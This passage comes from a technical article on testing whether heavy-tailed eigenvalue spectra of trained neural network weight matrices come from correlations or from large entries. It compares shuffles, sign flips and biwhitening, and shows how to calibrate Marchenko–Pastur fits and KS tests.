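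Subtracting row means also makes every row sum to zero, so one of the M eigenvalues becomes exactly zero. The original and shuffled matrices should be centred in the same way before comparison.

### How statisticians met the same choice

Statisticians doing factor analysis have had to choose between such controls since the 1960s. A typical data table has one row per student and one column per test, and they want to find how many underlying factors, such as skills, explain the scores. They usually model the table as a low-rank signal plus noise, as Martin and Mahoney do for weight matrices. Each factor strong enough to detect then produces a singular value larger than noise alone would.

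In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which estimates the noise level by simulation. The analyst simulates independent data with the same variances as the real data, and accepts a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding simulated eigenvalue (Dobriban and Owen, 2017, *Deterministic parallel analysis*). Horn used the mean of the simulated eigenvalues as the cut-off, but later users often choose the 95th percentile. The method did well in comparisons, though when it erred, it usually overestimated the number of factors.

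Simulating random data requires choosing a distribution. Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu's 1992 version of parallel analysis instead shuffles the real data within each column. This control suits a table of test scores with a row for each student and a column for each test. Tests can have different scales, so scores should stay in their own columns, but they can move between rows because students are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. A weight matrix gives no comparable reason to shuffle within columns rather than within rows, since both correspond to particular units of the network.

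*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) develops a rigorous theory of the permutation version. The theory requires the shuffle to leave the distribution of the noise unchanged and to reduce the largest singular value of the signal almost to zero. The noise condition holds, for example, if the columns are independent and the entries within each column are exchangeable.

The signal condition fails for some patterns. Dobriban notes that a matrix of all ones is the same after every permutation, which is why C keeps its spike. A signal confined to one column also survives, because shuffling a column does not change its norm. D is the same case with rows and columns exchanged. A factor does not have to affect many variables, though. In Dobriban's simulations with 500 samples and 300 variables, six were enough for the method to find the right number of factors.

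In factor analysis, a signal that remains after shuffling is a problem because it raises the estimated noise level and can hide real factors. Researchers studying trained weights, however, look for such signals.

### When a strong pattern hides a weaker one

Shuffling turns a pattern into noise, and a stronger pattern produces stronger noise. In a rough calculation, Dobriban finds that after shuffling, a spread-out pattern of strength s in an N × M matrix has a largest singular value of about s(1/√N + 1/√M). This can exceed the singular values of weaker patterns in the original matrix, an effect called shadowing. Dobriban simulated two factors, keeping the weaker one fixed while strengthening the other. The method began to miss the weaker factor when the other was about four times as strong, and consistently found only one factor above about six times.

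In the 1000 by 250 matrix, a spread pattern with shifts of 1 instead of 0.12 has strength 500. It contributes as much to the sum of squares as the noise does, so after a shuffle the entries have a variance of 2 and the edge rises from 2.25 to 4.5. A separate pattern of strength 50 has an eigenvalue of 3.85 in the original matrix, which is well above the true noise edge but below the shuffled one, so it would look like noise when compared with the shuffled spectrum.

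All four controls have this weakness because they all preserve the sum of squares. When a trained layer has a few dominant singular values, the shuffled edge can lie well above the edge of the noise in the original matrix, so counting the original eigenvalues beyond the shuffled edge can miss some that stand out from the noise.

### Unequal variances and random signs

The opposite error occurs when the noise variance differs between entries. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) shows that a column-wise shuffle gives each entry the average variance of its column. In one example, half of the observations had a noise variance of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. After the shuffle, every entry had a variance of 0.5, and the leading singular values were much smaller than in the original. The original matrix contained only noise, yet it appeared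 to have many real components when compared with its shuffled version. In another example, with one true component and unequal noise, the permutation method selected eleven components.

One proposed alternative to shuffling is to give each entry a random sign. This leaves each magnitude in place, so it preserves differences in variance between rows, columns and individual cells. For a matrix of any size, if the entries are independent and symmetric about zero, the original is statistically no different from its sign-randomized versions. Its top singular value therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding those of all of 19 such versions.

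With signflips, strong patterns can still hide weaker ones, but Hong and colleagues prove that this happens only when the difference in strength is large. For spread-out patterns, signflips reduce the strongest one's strength by a factor of about the square root of the matrix's shorter side. A pattern concentrated on a few entries survives the signflips, as in matrix B. The exact guarantee also requires symmetric noise, though the method often works without it for large matrices.

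Correlated noise also causes errors. When noise entries within each block depended on one another, ordinary signflips gave too many components, while flipping each block as a unit gave the right number. For weight matrices, a researcher is testing the dependence among entries, so they would normally want ordinary signflips.

The choice of control can greatly change the result. Hong and colleagues analysed 5000 quasar spectra measured at 1081 wavelengths, with noise that varied across both spectra and wavelengths. They compared each singular value either with the one of the same rank in the randomized data or with the largest one in the randomized data. Shuffling the entries within each column selected 133 components with the same-rank comparison and one with the largest-value comparison. Randomly flipping the signs of the entries selected four and two, respectively. The researchers suspect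 that shuffling did not reduce the strongest component enough, and that this component then hid the rest.

Sign randomization is less useful if the differences in magnitude are themselves of interest. If training enlarges all the weights of one neuron, as in matrix D, randomizing the signs keeps the larger magnitudes, so the resulting spike appears in both the trained and the randomized spectra. Agreement between the two spectra therefore does not mean that training left the spectrum unaffected.

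### Rescaling the rows and columns

Another approach is to even out the variances first and then use the ordinary MP edge. In *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix*, Landa, Zhang and Kluger (2021) multiply each row and column by a factor chosen so that the noise has an average variance of 1 in every row and column. An algorithm finds the factors by alternately rescaling the rows and the columns until both sets of averages are 1. This does not change the rank of the signal. The variances of individual entries may still differ, but Landa and colleagues prove that in large matrices the rescaled noise follows the MP law and its top eigenvalue converges to the usual edge.

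The proof requires that the largest variance be at most a fixed multiple of the smallest, and that the noise not have very heavy tails. The factors may also fail to exist if the matrix has too many zeros in the wrong places. They are guaranteed to exist if most entries in every row and every column are nonzero, but a heavily pruned weight matrix may not meet this condition.

Strong patterns cause biwhitening less trouble because it does not estimate the noise from a randomized copy of the signal. Landa and colleagues tested it on simulated 500 by 750 tables of counts with 20 true components. Methods that assumed equal variances performed poorly when the noise was very uneven, and permutations and signflips performed poorly when one component was much stronger than the rest. Biwhitening found the correct number of components in both settings. In simulations by Hong and colleagues, biwhitening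 and signflips both coped with uneven noise. But in 100 trials with pure noise of equal variance, biwhitening wrongly reported a component in eight trials, while signflips never did.

The method was designed for counts, whose variance can be estimated from their size, but weights have no such relation. For such data, Hong and colleagues estimate each entry's variance by its square, so scaling the rows and columns makes the average squared entry equal to 1 in each of them. *The Dyson Equalizer* (2023) estimates similar row and column factors for noise with unknown variances. Its estimators assume that each variance is the product of a row factor and a column factor, but they remain accurate in many other cases.

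Rescaling by squared entries keeps the spikes of toy matrices A and C, whose rows and columns already have nearly equal norms. It removes the spike of D by shrinking the enlarged row. It also removes the spike of B, because the squares in each rescaled row add up to 250. No entry can then be larger than √250, or about 16, and a single entry must be larger than 22.4 to produce a spike. Rescaling removes single-entry spikes from matrices of any shape, since the largest possible entry, √M, is never larger than the threshold, (NM)^(1/4).

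Biwhitening is therefore unsuitable for testing whether large entries cause an outlier. It can show that a spread-out pattern remains after it removes differences in scale.

### Shuffling as a test of function

Researchers have also shuffled weights to learn what a network needs to work. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tested whether early training produces only a useful distribution of weights, which a shuffle would preserve, or also a useful arrangement. They removed most of the weights from image classifiers, shuffled the values that the remaining weights had early in training, and trained the networks from there.

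The arrangement of the weights mattered. Shuffling them across the whole network or within each layer after 500 or 2000 training steps made the networks do no better than if they had started from their original random weights. Shuffling only within each neuron's incoming or outgoing weights, which resembles a row-wise or column-wise shuffle, was as harmful as shuffling the whole layer.

Shuffling within convolutional filters, the small blocks of weights that an image network applies across a picture, did slightly less damage than shuffling within layers. It also changed the weights less, with a standard deviation of 0.092 compared with 0.143. When Frankle and colleagues exchanged only weights of the same sign, the standard deviation of the changes within filters fell to 0.049 and performance improved substantially. Across all their experiments, including some that only added noise, larger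 changes tended to go with lower accuracy (correlations of about −0.7). Part of the difference between the shuffles may therefore come from how much each one changed the weights rather than which structure it preserved.

Later work found a similar dependence in transformers. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) shuffled pretrained weights within each layer before training the models further. On two of the tasks, including addition, this removed much of the benefit of pretraining, so the values of the weights alone could not account for that benefit.

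These experiments measure performance, which doesn't show whether a shuffle changed the spectrum. Permuting whole columns can change a network's output but leaves every singular value unchanged. A shuffle can also remove a spike from the spectrum without reducing performance.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives random networks one property of pretrained weights at a time and measures how well their inputs can be recovered. Copying the pretrained singular values lowered recoverability in all 13 models, while copying the singular vectors raised it in 11 of them. No single property explained the difference between pretrained and random networks across the models. A control that compares only singular values therefore leaves out the singular vectors, which also affect how a network processes its input.

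### Which control to use

Subtracting the overall mean and applying a global shuffle tests whether the sizes of the weights alone can produce an outlier. An outlier that remains is most likely due to large entries. If the mean isn't subtracted, it could also cause the outlier.

Adding sign randomization to the global shuffle tests whether a spike or a long tail in the original spectrum requires correlations. If the feature disappears under both controls, as in matrix A, it depends on how the signs are arranged, and differences in scale cannot explain it. If it disappears under the global shuffle but remains under sign randomization, as in matrix D, the positions of the large magnitudes are enough to produce it. If a tail shrinks only partly under sign randomization, differences in scale account for some of it and the arrangement of signs for the rest.

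The row-wise and column-wise shuffles are most useful for finding whether rows or columns differ in scale. A spike that survives only the row-wise shuffle and sign randomization points to rows with unusually large norms, and one that survives only the column-wise shuffle and sign randomization points to columns with unusually large norms. A spike that survives the row-wise shuffle but not sign randomization may come from unequal row means, which can be checked by subtracting the row means and repeating the test.

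The MP edge is a suitable reference for the global shuffle of a centred matrix without extreme entries. After the other three controls, the variance can still differ between rows, columns or cells, so the edge of the noise can lie well above the MP value. In that case, the original spectrum should be compared with the randomized spectra instead of the MP edge.

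## Running the shuffle and calibrating the comparison

A global shuffle takes one line of code. Most of the work lies in deciding where the noise ends, because an eigenvalue counts as an outlier only relative to a fitted bulk and a cutoff. For one layer, the procedure is:

1. Take the layer's weights, reshape them into a matrix if they have more than two dimensions, and transpose it if necessary so that N is at least M.
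2. Subtract the mean of all the entries and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of X for this matrix.
4. Permute all NM entries at random and compute the eigenvalues again. Repeat with fresh permutations.
5. Fit the MP law to the shuffled spectra, and add an allowance for finite-size fluctuation to the fitted bulk edge. The result is the cutoff.
6. Count the shuffled eigenvalues above the cutoff.
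7. Compare the original spectrum with the shuffled ones.

Prakash and Martin's published procedure for finding correlation traps consists of the shuffle, the fit and the count. It does not use the original spectrum, because a trap is defined as a feature of the shuffled matrix. Explaining a tail in the original spectrum also requires steps 3 and 7.

### Preparing the layer

Fully connected layers are already matrices, but a convolutional layer is not, and it can be flattened in more than one way. A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels can become a single 576 by 128 matrix, or nine 128 by 64 matrices, one for each position in the filter. With unit variance, the bulk edge is 2.17 for the large matrix and 2.91 for the small ones. A single weight produces an outlier above 16.5 standard deviations in the large matrix and above 9.5 in the small ones, so a weight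 of 14 standard deviations produces an outlier only if the layer is split. Researchers can compare outlier counts between layers only if they flattened the layers in the same way.

Very narrow layers are unsuitable. Martin and Mahoney left out the last layer of LeNet5 because it has only 10 eigenvalues. Prakash and Martin included a layer of the same width in their digit classifier, and in one set of runs it averaged 5.5 outliers late in training. That is more than half of its eigenvalues, so the rest can hardly serve as a bulk.

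Subtracting the mean usually takes little effort, and it rules out a nonzero mean as the source of any outliers that remain. In the digit classifier, Prakash and Martin counted an average of 38.2 outliers across the three layers over 50 shuffles without centring, and 36.4 with it. A nonzero mean is a rank-one pattern, so it should add at most about one outlier per layer. The drop of about two is consistent with that, and nearly all of the outliers remain after centring.

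Dividing by the standard deviation makes the average eigenvalue almost exactly 1. For a layer without outliers, the bulk edge then depends only on Q.

### How many times to shuffle

A few shuffles are enough to reveal an outlier that appears every time, like the one in matrix B, but estimating an average count takes more. Prakash and Martin used 50. Their total averaged 38.2 with a standard deviation of 2.4 between shuffles, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.3.

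A p-value needs more. Suppose that b out of B shuffled matrices have a top eigenvalue at least as large as the original's. If the positions of the weights carry no information, the original is just one more random arrangement, and the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

The added 1 in the numerator counts the original matrix, so p can never be zero. Its smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), so a result at the 1% level requires at least 99 shuffles. More shuffles lower this minimum but don't change the size of the effect, which is the more useful result. For matrix A, 99 shuffles would give p = 0.01 and 999 would give p = 0.001, but the top eigenvalue falls from 4.9 to 2.3 in both cases.

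### Fitting the bulk when there are outliers

Once the shape of the matrix is known, the MP law has one free parameter, the variance σ². Setting σ² to the variance of all the entries makes the calculated edge too high when there are outlier eigenvalues. The average eigenvalue equals the total variance, so a few very large eigenvalues raise it above the variance of the noise.

Martin and Mahoney correct for this by starting from their shuffled baseline. They recommend at least 100 shuffles to estimate its variance, σ²_shuf. Shuffling preserves the sum of squares, so this baseline still includes the variance that the outliers took up in the original matrix. To estimate the variance of the original bulk, they subtract the share of the K outlying eigenvalues:

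σ²_bulk ≈ σ²_shuf − (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)/M.

The uncorrected baseline can be a large overestimate, though they describe it as a slight one. In the previous section's shadowing example, a pattern of strength 500 doubled the variance of the entries to 2 and raised the shuffled edge from 2.25 to 4.5. The pattern's eigenvalue in the original matrix is about 251. Dividing this eigenvalue by 250 and subtracting the result from the variance of 2 leaves about 1, which puts the edge back near 2.25. The weaker pattern's eigenvalue of 3.85 is then above the edge again.

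The correction requires deciding which eigenvalues are outliers, which can be hard. Martin and Mahoney compared two fits to the original spectrum of one layer in their scaled-down AlexNet, averaged over ten training runs. Placing the edge where the bulk visibly ended gave 9 spikes, but the MP curve then predicted more eigenvalues just below the edge than the layer had. Matching the density just below the edge gave a lower edge and 18 eigenvalues beyond it. They considered the second fit better if the bulk follows the MP law, and noted that the difference is hard to see in a single run.

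An alternative is to ignore the ends of the spectrum when fitting. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, use the BEMA algorithm, which fits the MP law only to the middle eigenvalues, so a few spikes have little influence on the estimated variance. Another setting controls how conservative the edge estimate is, and it noticeably affected the estimate in their example with a known edge of 4. They also test the fit only in the middle range, which is reasonable for a spectrum with a few spikes but cannot detect a bulk that fades gradually into a tail.

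### What WeightWatcher does

Most published counts of correlation traps come from WeightWatcher, an open-source tool from Martin's firm, Calculation Consulting. KDnuggets' *How to Determine if Your Machine Learning Model is Overtrained* (2021) demonstrates it on VGG19, an image classifier. The call `watcher.analyze(plot=True, randomize=True)` analyses and plots each layer, with the shuffle included. The tool's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *The WeightWatcher tool for predicting the accuracy of Deep Neural Networks*, lists metrics including `num_spikes`, which counts outliers, and `rand_distance`, which measures how far a layer's spectrum is from a random one.

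According to Prakash and Martin, the tool rescales the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix, smooths them with a kernel density estimate, and uses the smoothed curve to find the variance at which the MP law best describes the bulk. If the fitted σ is below 1, the tool checks for outliers beyond both edges, with a correction for finite-size fluctuation at the upper edge. This condition makes sense for a matrix with a total variance of 1, because the bulk can have a smaller variance only if some of the total lies outside it.

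In the first layer of the digit classifier, which is 784 by 200, the fitted σ was about 1.002 early in training and 0.949 after the network's accuracy on new images had collapsed. The second value gives a variance σ² of 0.90, which puts the bulk edge for this shape at 2.04. An analyst who used the total variance would put the edge at 2.27 and miss any outliers between the two.

Prakash and Martin leave the fit and the cutoff to the software, which makes the count reproducible and prevents them from adjusting either one separately for each stage of training. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) used the same tool but combined the fit with visual inspection to decide whether a layer had traps, which did not guarantee a reproducible count. With automatic fitting, the result depends on the software version. Prakash and Martin used 0.7.5.5, which still made up 85% of recent downloads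 according to pepy.tech's *weightwatcher*, although version 0.7.7 came out in February 2026.

### Setting the cutoff

The natural unit for the allowance above the bulk edge is the typical Tracy–Widom fluctuation, about 0.02 for the 1000 by 250 matrix. In Gaussian noise, the top eigenvalue exceeds the edge by more than one unit about 5% of the time and by more than two units about 1% of the time. A cutoff one unit above the edge would therefore produce false outliers in about 5% of clean layers, so a survey of a model with hundreds of layers needs a higher cutoff.

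Prakash and Martin define a trap as an eigenvalue beyond the fitted edge plus the scale of these fluctuations. Their software seems to be stricter in practice, since it found no outliers in 375 shuffled spectra from early in training, where that cutoff should have flagged nearly 20. The condition on σ may be the reason, because the software doesn't search for outliers in a layer with a fitted σ of 1.002. This reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a real outlier too small to pull the fitted σ below 1.

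### Choosing a statistic

The top eigenvalue is the simplest statistic, and comparing the original with its own shuffles does not require an MP fit. It works well for a single spike but does not describe the rest of a long tail. Martin and Mahoney also use the ratio of the bulk edge to the top eigenvalue, which they call the MP soft rank. This ratio equals 1 for noise and approaches 0 as the top eigenvalue grows.

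An outlier count describes more of the tail than the top eigenvalue does, but it doesn't measure how far each eigenvalue lies beyond the cutoff. The two can change in opposite directions. Suppose the 1000 by 250 noise matrix contains 20 entries of 40 standard deviations, all in the same row. Together they form a rank-one pattern that produces one eigenvalue of about 33. A shuffle scatters the entries, and each produces its own outlier near 3.0. The count rises from one to about 20, while the top eigenvalue falls by a factor of ten.

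Distances between whole spectra have the opposite weakness. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest difference between two spectra in the share of eigenvalues below any given level. One spike among 250 eigenvalues changes that share by only 0.4 percentage points, however large the spike is. Matrix A's spike would therefore hardly affect the KS distance, but the distance does detect a bulk with the wrong shape.

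The fitted exponent α allows comparison with the literature on heavy tails, but it is the least reliable measure after a shuffle. A fitting program returns an exponent for any spectrum, even an MP bulk with no power-law tail. Martin and Mahoney found that their estimator was unreliable for random matrices whose entries had a tail index above 4, and shuffling a layer with ordinary weights produces such a matrix. A change in α from 2.3 to 5, for example, shows that the tail has become lighter, but the 5 cannot be interpreted by itself. For a long tail, the share of total variance above a common cutoff is easier to interpret because it can be computed for both spectra without assuming a power law.

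### Why ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values mislead

Since the cutoff comes from an MP fit, it is worth testing whether the shuffled spectrum follows the MP law. Statistical software converts a KS distance into a p-value, the probability that independent draws from the reference distribution would lie at least as far from it. For a spectrum, this p-value is almost always close to 1, so a high value is very little evidence of a good fit.

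Eigenvalues repel one another, so they are spaced along the MP curve much more evenly than independent draws would be. With 200 independent draws, the typical KS distance is about 0.06. For the first layer of the digit classifier, which has 200 eigenvalues, Prakash and Martin measured 0.012 early in training. The two distances differ by a larger factor in larger matrices, because the distance for M independent draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, while the distance for the M eigenvalues of a Gaussian matrix shrinks nearly as fast as 1/M. Prakash and Martin use this faster rate to prove that the ordinary p-value tends to 1 as a Gaussian matrix grows.

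Prakash and Martin demonstrated the effect with 1000 Gaussian matrices of the same shape as the layer. They used the true variance and removed no eigenvalues, so neither fitting nor selection could have improved the agreement. All 1000 p-values were above 0.99. When they replaced the eigenvalues with independent draws from the MP law, the p-values were as expected, with a median of 0.494 and 53 of the 1000 below 0.05.

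The test can accept spectra that no noise matrix would produce. With 200 eigenvalues, a p-value above 0.99 corresponds to a distance below about 0.031, so all 1000 Gaussian matrices were at least that close to the MP law. A layer at a distance of 0.05 would be further from the law than any of them, yet its ordinary p-value would be about 0.7. Estimating the variance from the same spectrum makes the problem worse, because it pulls the fitted curve towards the data. Published p-values of 0.95 or 0.99, such as those Landa and colleagues report for two real data sets, therefore do not indicate an unusually good fit.

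### Calibrating against whole matrices

The dependence among a layer's eigenvalues can be handled by comparing the layer with other matrices. Prakash and Martin generated 1000 Gaussian matrices with the layer's dimensions and centred, standardized and shuffled each one in the same way as the trained matrix. For every shuffle, they chose the variance that minimized the KS distance to the MP law, then averaged each matrix's distances over its shuffles. Each matrix contributes only this average, so the comparison doesn't require its eigenvalues to be independent.

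The p-value is again (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is now the number of Gaussian matrices whose average distance is at least as large as the trained layer's. With B = 1000, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001. A check on 1000 further Gaussian matrices gave a median p-value of 0.480, with 54 p-values below 0.05, close to what a correct test should give.

For the first layer of the digit classifier, trained without a penalty on large weights, the results were:

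| Stage of training | Training step | Average KS distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the network generalizes | 140 | 1.191% | 0.112 |
| While it generalizes well | 66,667 | 1.130% | 0.941 |
| After its accuracy collapses | 10,000,000 | 13.516% | 1/1001 |

The first two distances are nearly equal, but their p-values, 0.112 and 0.941, are far apart because averaging over shuffles makes the reference distribution very narrow. About 830 of the 1000 Gaussian matrices have distances between 1.130% and 1.191%. The difference in p-values therefore should not be taken as a sign of change between the two stages, and neither p-value gives evidence against the MP law.

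The collapsed layer is more than ten times as far from the MP law as the others, and outliers cannot explain all of the gap. Prakash and Martin counted nine outliers in a collapsed version of this layer. Nine out of 200 eigenvalues can shift the cumulative distribution by at most 4.5 percentage points. When they removed the outliers and refitted the rest, applying the same steps to the Gaussian matrices, the distance was still 7.6% and the p-value still 1/1001. The bulk no longer has the MP shape, so the cutoff calculated from it is approximate. An eigenvalue far beyond the cutoff is still clearly unusual, but the exact number of outliers is less certain.

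The choice of reference matrices determines what the p-value tests. Comparing a shuffled layer with Gaussian matrices tests whether its weights, in random order, behave like ordinary noise, so a small p-value can result from the entry distribution alone. Prakash and Martin also generated matrices by drawing from the layer's own weights, but their reported p-values use the Gaussian ones. Matrices drawn from the layer's own weights would be the wrong reference for this test, because they would contain the same large weights and the shuffled layer would look typical. However, the layer's own shuffles are the right reference for its original spectrum when testing whether the arrangement of the weights matters.

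### Shuffling or drawing with replacement

In the comparison described earlier, drawing weights with replacement and shuffling them gave almost the same average number of outliers late in training, 33.76 and 33.99. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.21 to 0.62. In the middle stage, the averages were 2.28 and 2.33. Prakash and Martin used 25 random seeds for each method on three layers at each of the 15 checkpoints, for a total of 2250 fits.

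They also report a correlation of 0.9993 between the two methods across checkpoints. Any two methods whose counts both jump from zero to about 34 outliers would be highly correlated, so the interval is better evidence that the choice of method hardly affects the average.

This agreement is expected when a layer has many large weights, because drawing with replacement selects each weight once on average, and omissions and repetitions roughly cancel. The count does vary more from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of 3.57 compared with 2.89 for shuffling. The methods differ more when a single weight produces the outlier. A shuffle of matrix B always contains the large entry, while a draw with replacement omits it about 37% of the time, and the outlier then disappears.

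Prakash and Martin prefer shuffling to drawing entries with replacement because shuffling preserves the entry distribution exactly. Late in training, drawing with replacement changed a layer's standard deviation by 2.7% on average, which shifts the bulk edge by about 5% unless the researcher standardizes the matrix again.

### Reading the result

The final step is to compare each original eigenvalue with the shuffled eigenvalue of the same rank, the largest with the largest and so on, and to check both against the cutoff. The table applies to a centred matrix and a global shuffle.

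| Result of the shuffle | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tail vanishes and only an MP bulk remains | The tail depends on how the weights are arranged. Their sizes alone do not produce it. | Whether the cause is correlation or a difference in scale between rows or columns |
| The tail shrinks, but some outliers remain | Large weights are enough to produce outliers of the remaining size. The rest of the tail depends on the arrangement. | How much each cause contributed to a particular eigenvalue of the original matrix |
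| The tail persists at about the same length | The sizes of the weights are enough to produce a tail of this length. | Whether the weights are also correlated, and whether the large ones affect what the network does |
| The shuffled bulk does not fit the MP law | The entry distribution differs from ordinary noise by more than a few extreme values. | The exact number of outliers, since the cutoff is unreliable |

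## Testing whether a heavy-tailed spectrum comes from correlations

Martin and Mahoney infer from the heavy-tailed spectra of large trained networks that the weights are correlated. If they are right, globally shuffling the weights of a heavy-tailed layer should remove the tail from its spectrum, except for any part that comes from very large weights.

### Shuffled spectra of trained layers

Few researchers have published shuffled spectra of heavy-tailed layers from well-trained networks. The shuffled layer that Martin and Mahoney illustrate follows the MP law, but its spectrum before shuffling had only a bulk and some spikes, with a top eigenvalue of about 4. They trained that network with batches of 16 examples. Training the same network with batches of 2 produced a heavy-tailed spectrum, and shuffling that version would have been a more direct test. The first layer of Prakash and Martin's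 digit classifier also followed the MP law after shuffling, as long as the network generalized well.

*A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (Liu, 2026) reports the largest comparison, between matrices from two small language models and their shuffled copies. The table shows how many matrices had a heavier upper tail than their shuffled copies.

| Measure of the tail | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (168 matrices) | Pythia-70M (24 matrices) |
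|---|---|---|
| Share of the total in the top ten eigenvalues | 159 | 23 |
| Excess over the MP law | 162 | 24 |
| Estimated tail exponent | 162 | 24 |

If the weights were arranged at random, only about half of the matrices would have a heavier tail than their shuffles. The sizes of the weights therefore can't account for the whole tail in most of these matrices.

The counts don't show how much of the tail the shuffle removed. A matrix whose top ten eigenvalues fell from 40% of the total to 5% counts the same as one where they fell from 5.1% to 5%. Some shuffled matrices may still have had outliers. Liu also used only the global shuffle, so differences in scale between rows or columns could explain part of the result.

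### What is known about the entries

A shuffle is unnecessary if no weight in the layer comes near the single-entry threshold of (NM)^(1/4) standard deviations, because any tail in the layer's spectrum must then come from how the weights are arranged. Weights with the Gaussian-like or Laplace-like distributions reported for trained image models would meet this condition.

Hodgkinson and colleagues cite two earlier papers, including Martin and Mahoney's, for their more general claim that trained weights are not heavy-tailed. But in the relevant passage, Martin and Mahoney say only that a matrix with a heavy-tailed spectrum need not have heavy-tailed entries.

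Fitting a distribution to a histogram of weights isn't enough either, because the fit mostly describes typical weights. Forty extreme weights among four million (0.001%) would hardly affect the fit, but each could produce an outlier eigenvalue, so the largest weights need a separate check.

### Checking the last layer of AlexNet

Martin and Mahoney compared AlexNet's last layer to a Pareto model with μ = 2.5. The model also predicts how large the biggest weights would be if the entries followed that distribution.

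Suppose each weight has a random sign and exceeds t in absolute value with probability t^(−2.5), for t of at least 1. The variance of this distribution is μ/(μ − 2) = 5, so one standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The layer has 4096 × 1000 = 4,096,000 weights. On average, one of them exceeds

4,096,000^(1/2.5) ≈ 441,

which is about 197 standard deviations. The largest weight varies from one random matrix to the next, but it exceeds 140 standard deviations in nine matrices out of ten.

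The single-entry threshold for this layer is 4,096,000^(1/4), or 45 standard deviations. In the original units this is about 100.6, so the expected number of weights above it is

4,096,000 × 100.6^(−2.5) ≈ 40.

These 40 weights would contribute about 10% of the layer's total sum of squares. The next table compares the Pareto model with two lighter-tailed distributions. The eigenvalues are in units of the entry variance.

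| Prediction for a 4096 by 1000 layer | Gaussian | Laplace | Pareto, μ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, in standard deviations | 5 | 11 | 197 |
| Weights above the threshold of 45 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Top eigenvalue after a shuffle | 2.23 | 2.23 | about 11 |

The bulk edge of a matrix this size fluctuates randomly by only about 0.008, so a single shuffle would easily distinguish the Pareto model from the other two.

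Martin and Mahoney compared the spectra of the two matrices but not their largest weights. The trained weights are public, so it is easy to count how many lie more than 45 standard deviations from the mean. If dozens do, large entries explain much of the tail. If the largest weight is about 11 standard deviations from the mean, the tail comes entirely from how the weights are arranged. For anything in between, the shuffled spectrum would show whether the moderately large weights have a combined effect.

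The fitted spectral exponent cannot replace this check. For this layer α is 3.02, so the formula α = 1 + μ/2 gives a μ of about 4.04. The largest weight would then be about 31 standard deviations from zero, which is below the threshold, so the random matrix would usually have no outliers. Martin and Mahoney allow for finite-size effects and estimate μ at about 2.5 instead. They give a similar value for AlexNet's first layer, whose α is 2.29. The last layers of the five ResNet image models they list have α between 3.34 and 3.57. Taken literally, the formula gives these layers a μ between 4.7 and 5.1, and independent entries with μ in that range produce few outliers or none.

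### How noisy training could produce large weights

Hodgkinson and Mahoney wrote that heavy-tailed spectra might come from strong correlations, heavy-tailed weights or a combination of the two. They also showed theoretically how training could produce heavy-tailed weights.

A single weight illustrates the mechanism. Suppose each training step multiplies it by either 0.7 or 1.2, with equal probability, and then adds a little noise. The weight shrinks by 5% per step on average, but a long run of 1.2s can make it very large. Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that the resulting distribution has a power-law tail, and that its index μ is the value for which the average of the random factor raised to the power μ equals 1. Here this means

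(0.7^μ + 1.2^μ)/2 = 1,

which gives μ ≈ 2.6. If all the weights in AlexNet's last layer varied independently in this way, about 30 would exceed the threshold.

The weights in a real layer do not vary independently, because they are all updated from the same batches. A run of large factors may enlarge many weights together. This also increases the layer's standard deviation, so no single weight has to be unusually large compared with the rest. Hodgkinson and Mahoney left open whether their mechanism can produce a heavy-tailed spectrum.

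Five years later, Hodgkinson and colleagues no longer considered this mechanism a good explanation for ordinary networks. They claim that the entries are not heavy-tailed, and they note that the effect seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. The mechanism is still a possible explanation for layers that do contain extreme weights.

### How a tail can form without large weights

Heavy-tailed spectra don't require large weights. In the Pareto model of AlexNet's last layer, one could replace each of the 40 largest weights with a spread-out pattern of the same strength, like the one in matrix A. The strongest pattern would measure 197 standard deviations, but spread over four million entries it would shift each weight by only about 0.1 standard deviations. A pattern's eigenvalue depends on its strength, so 40 such patterns with random signs would produce nearly the same tail as the 40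 large weights. If the rest of the matrix were Gaussian noise, the entries would still look Gaussian, and a global shuffle would remove the tail.

This construction shows that correlations can produce the tail, but not why training would create patterns with such a wide range of strengths.

The heavy tail could come from the training data. Many data sets have a few strong patterns and a long series of weaker ones, with strengths that follow a power law, and a network that learns these patterns could end up with a similar spectrum in its weights. Hodgkinson and colleagues agree that the data matter, but argue that they can't be the only cause. If they were, different networks trained on the same data should have the same tail exponent. Martin and Mahoney's fits support this objection, giving exponents of 3.02, 2.09 and 3.54 for the last layers of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, which were all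 trained on ImageNet photographs.

*Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Kothapalli and colleagues trained one network to imitate another. Large training steps first created a single spike and later a heavy-tailed spectrum. This happened with both plain gradient descent and Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Every step used the full training set, so the tail could not have come from random batch noise.

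Liu's theorem describes how Adam might turn the first spike into a tail. In the model, each update adds to the leading eigenvalues in fixed proportions that fall as a power of their rank, so repeated updates pull the spectrum towards those proportions. However, the theorem assumes that a power law in rank already exists near the bulk edge once the first spike has appeared. It is therefore a better explanation of how training could strengthen a power law than of where the power law comes from. Liu presents the comparison with shuffled language-model matrices only as a plausibility check, since a single snapshot of the weights cannot test a theory of how they changed.

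**Structure in the matrix.** The explanation that Hodgkinson and colleagues propose starts from the way eigenvalues repel each other. They model the joint probability density of M eigenvalues as proportional to

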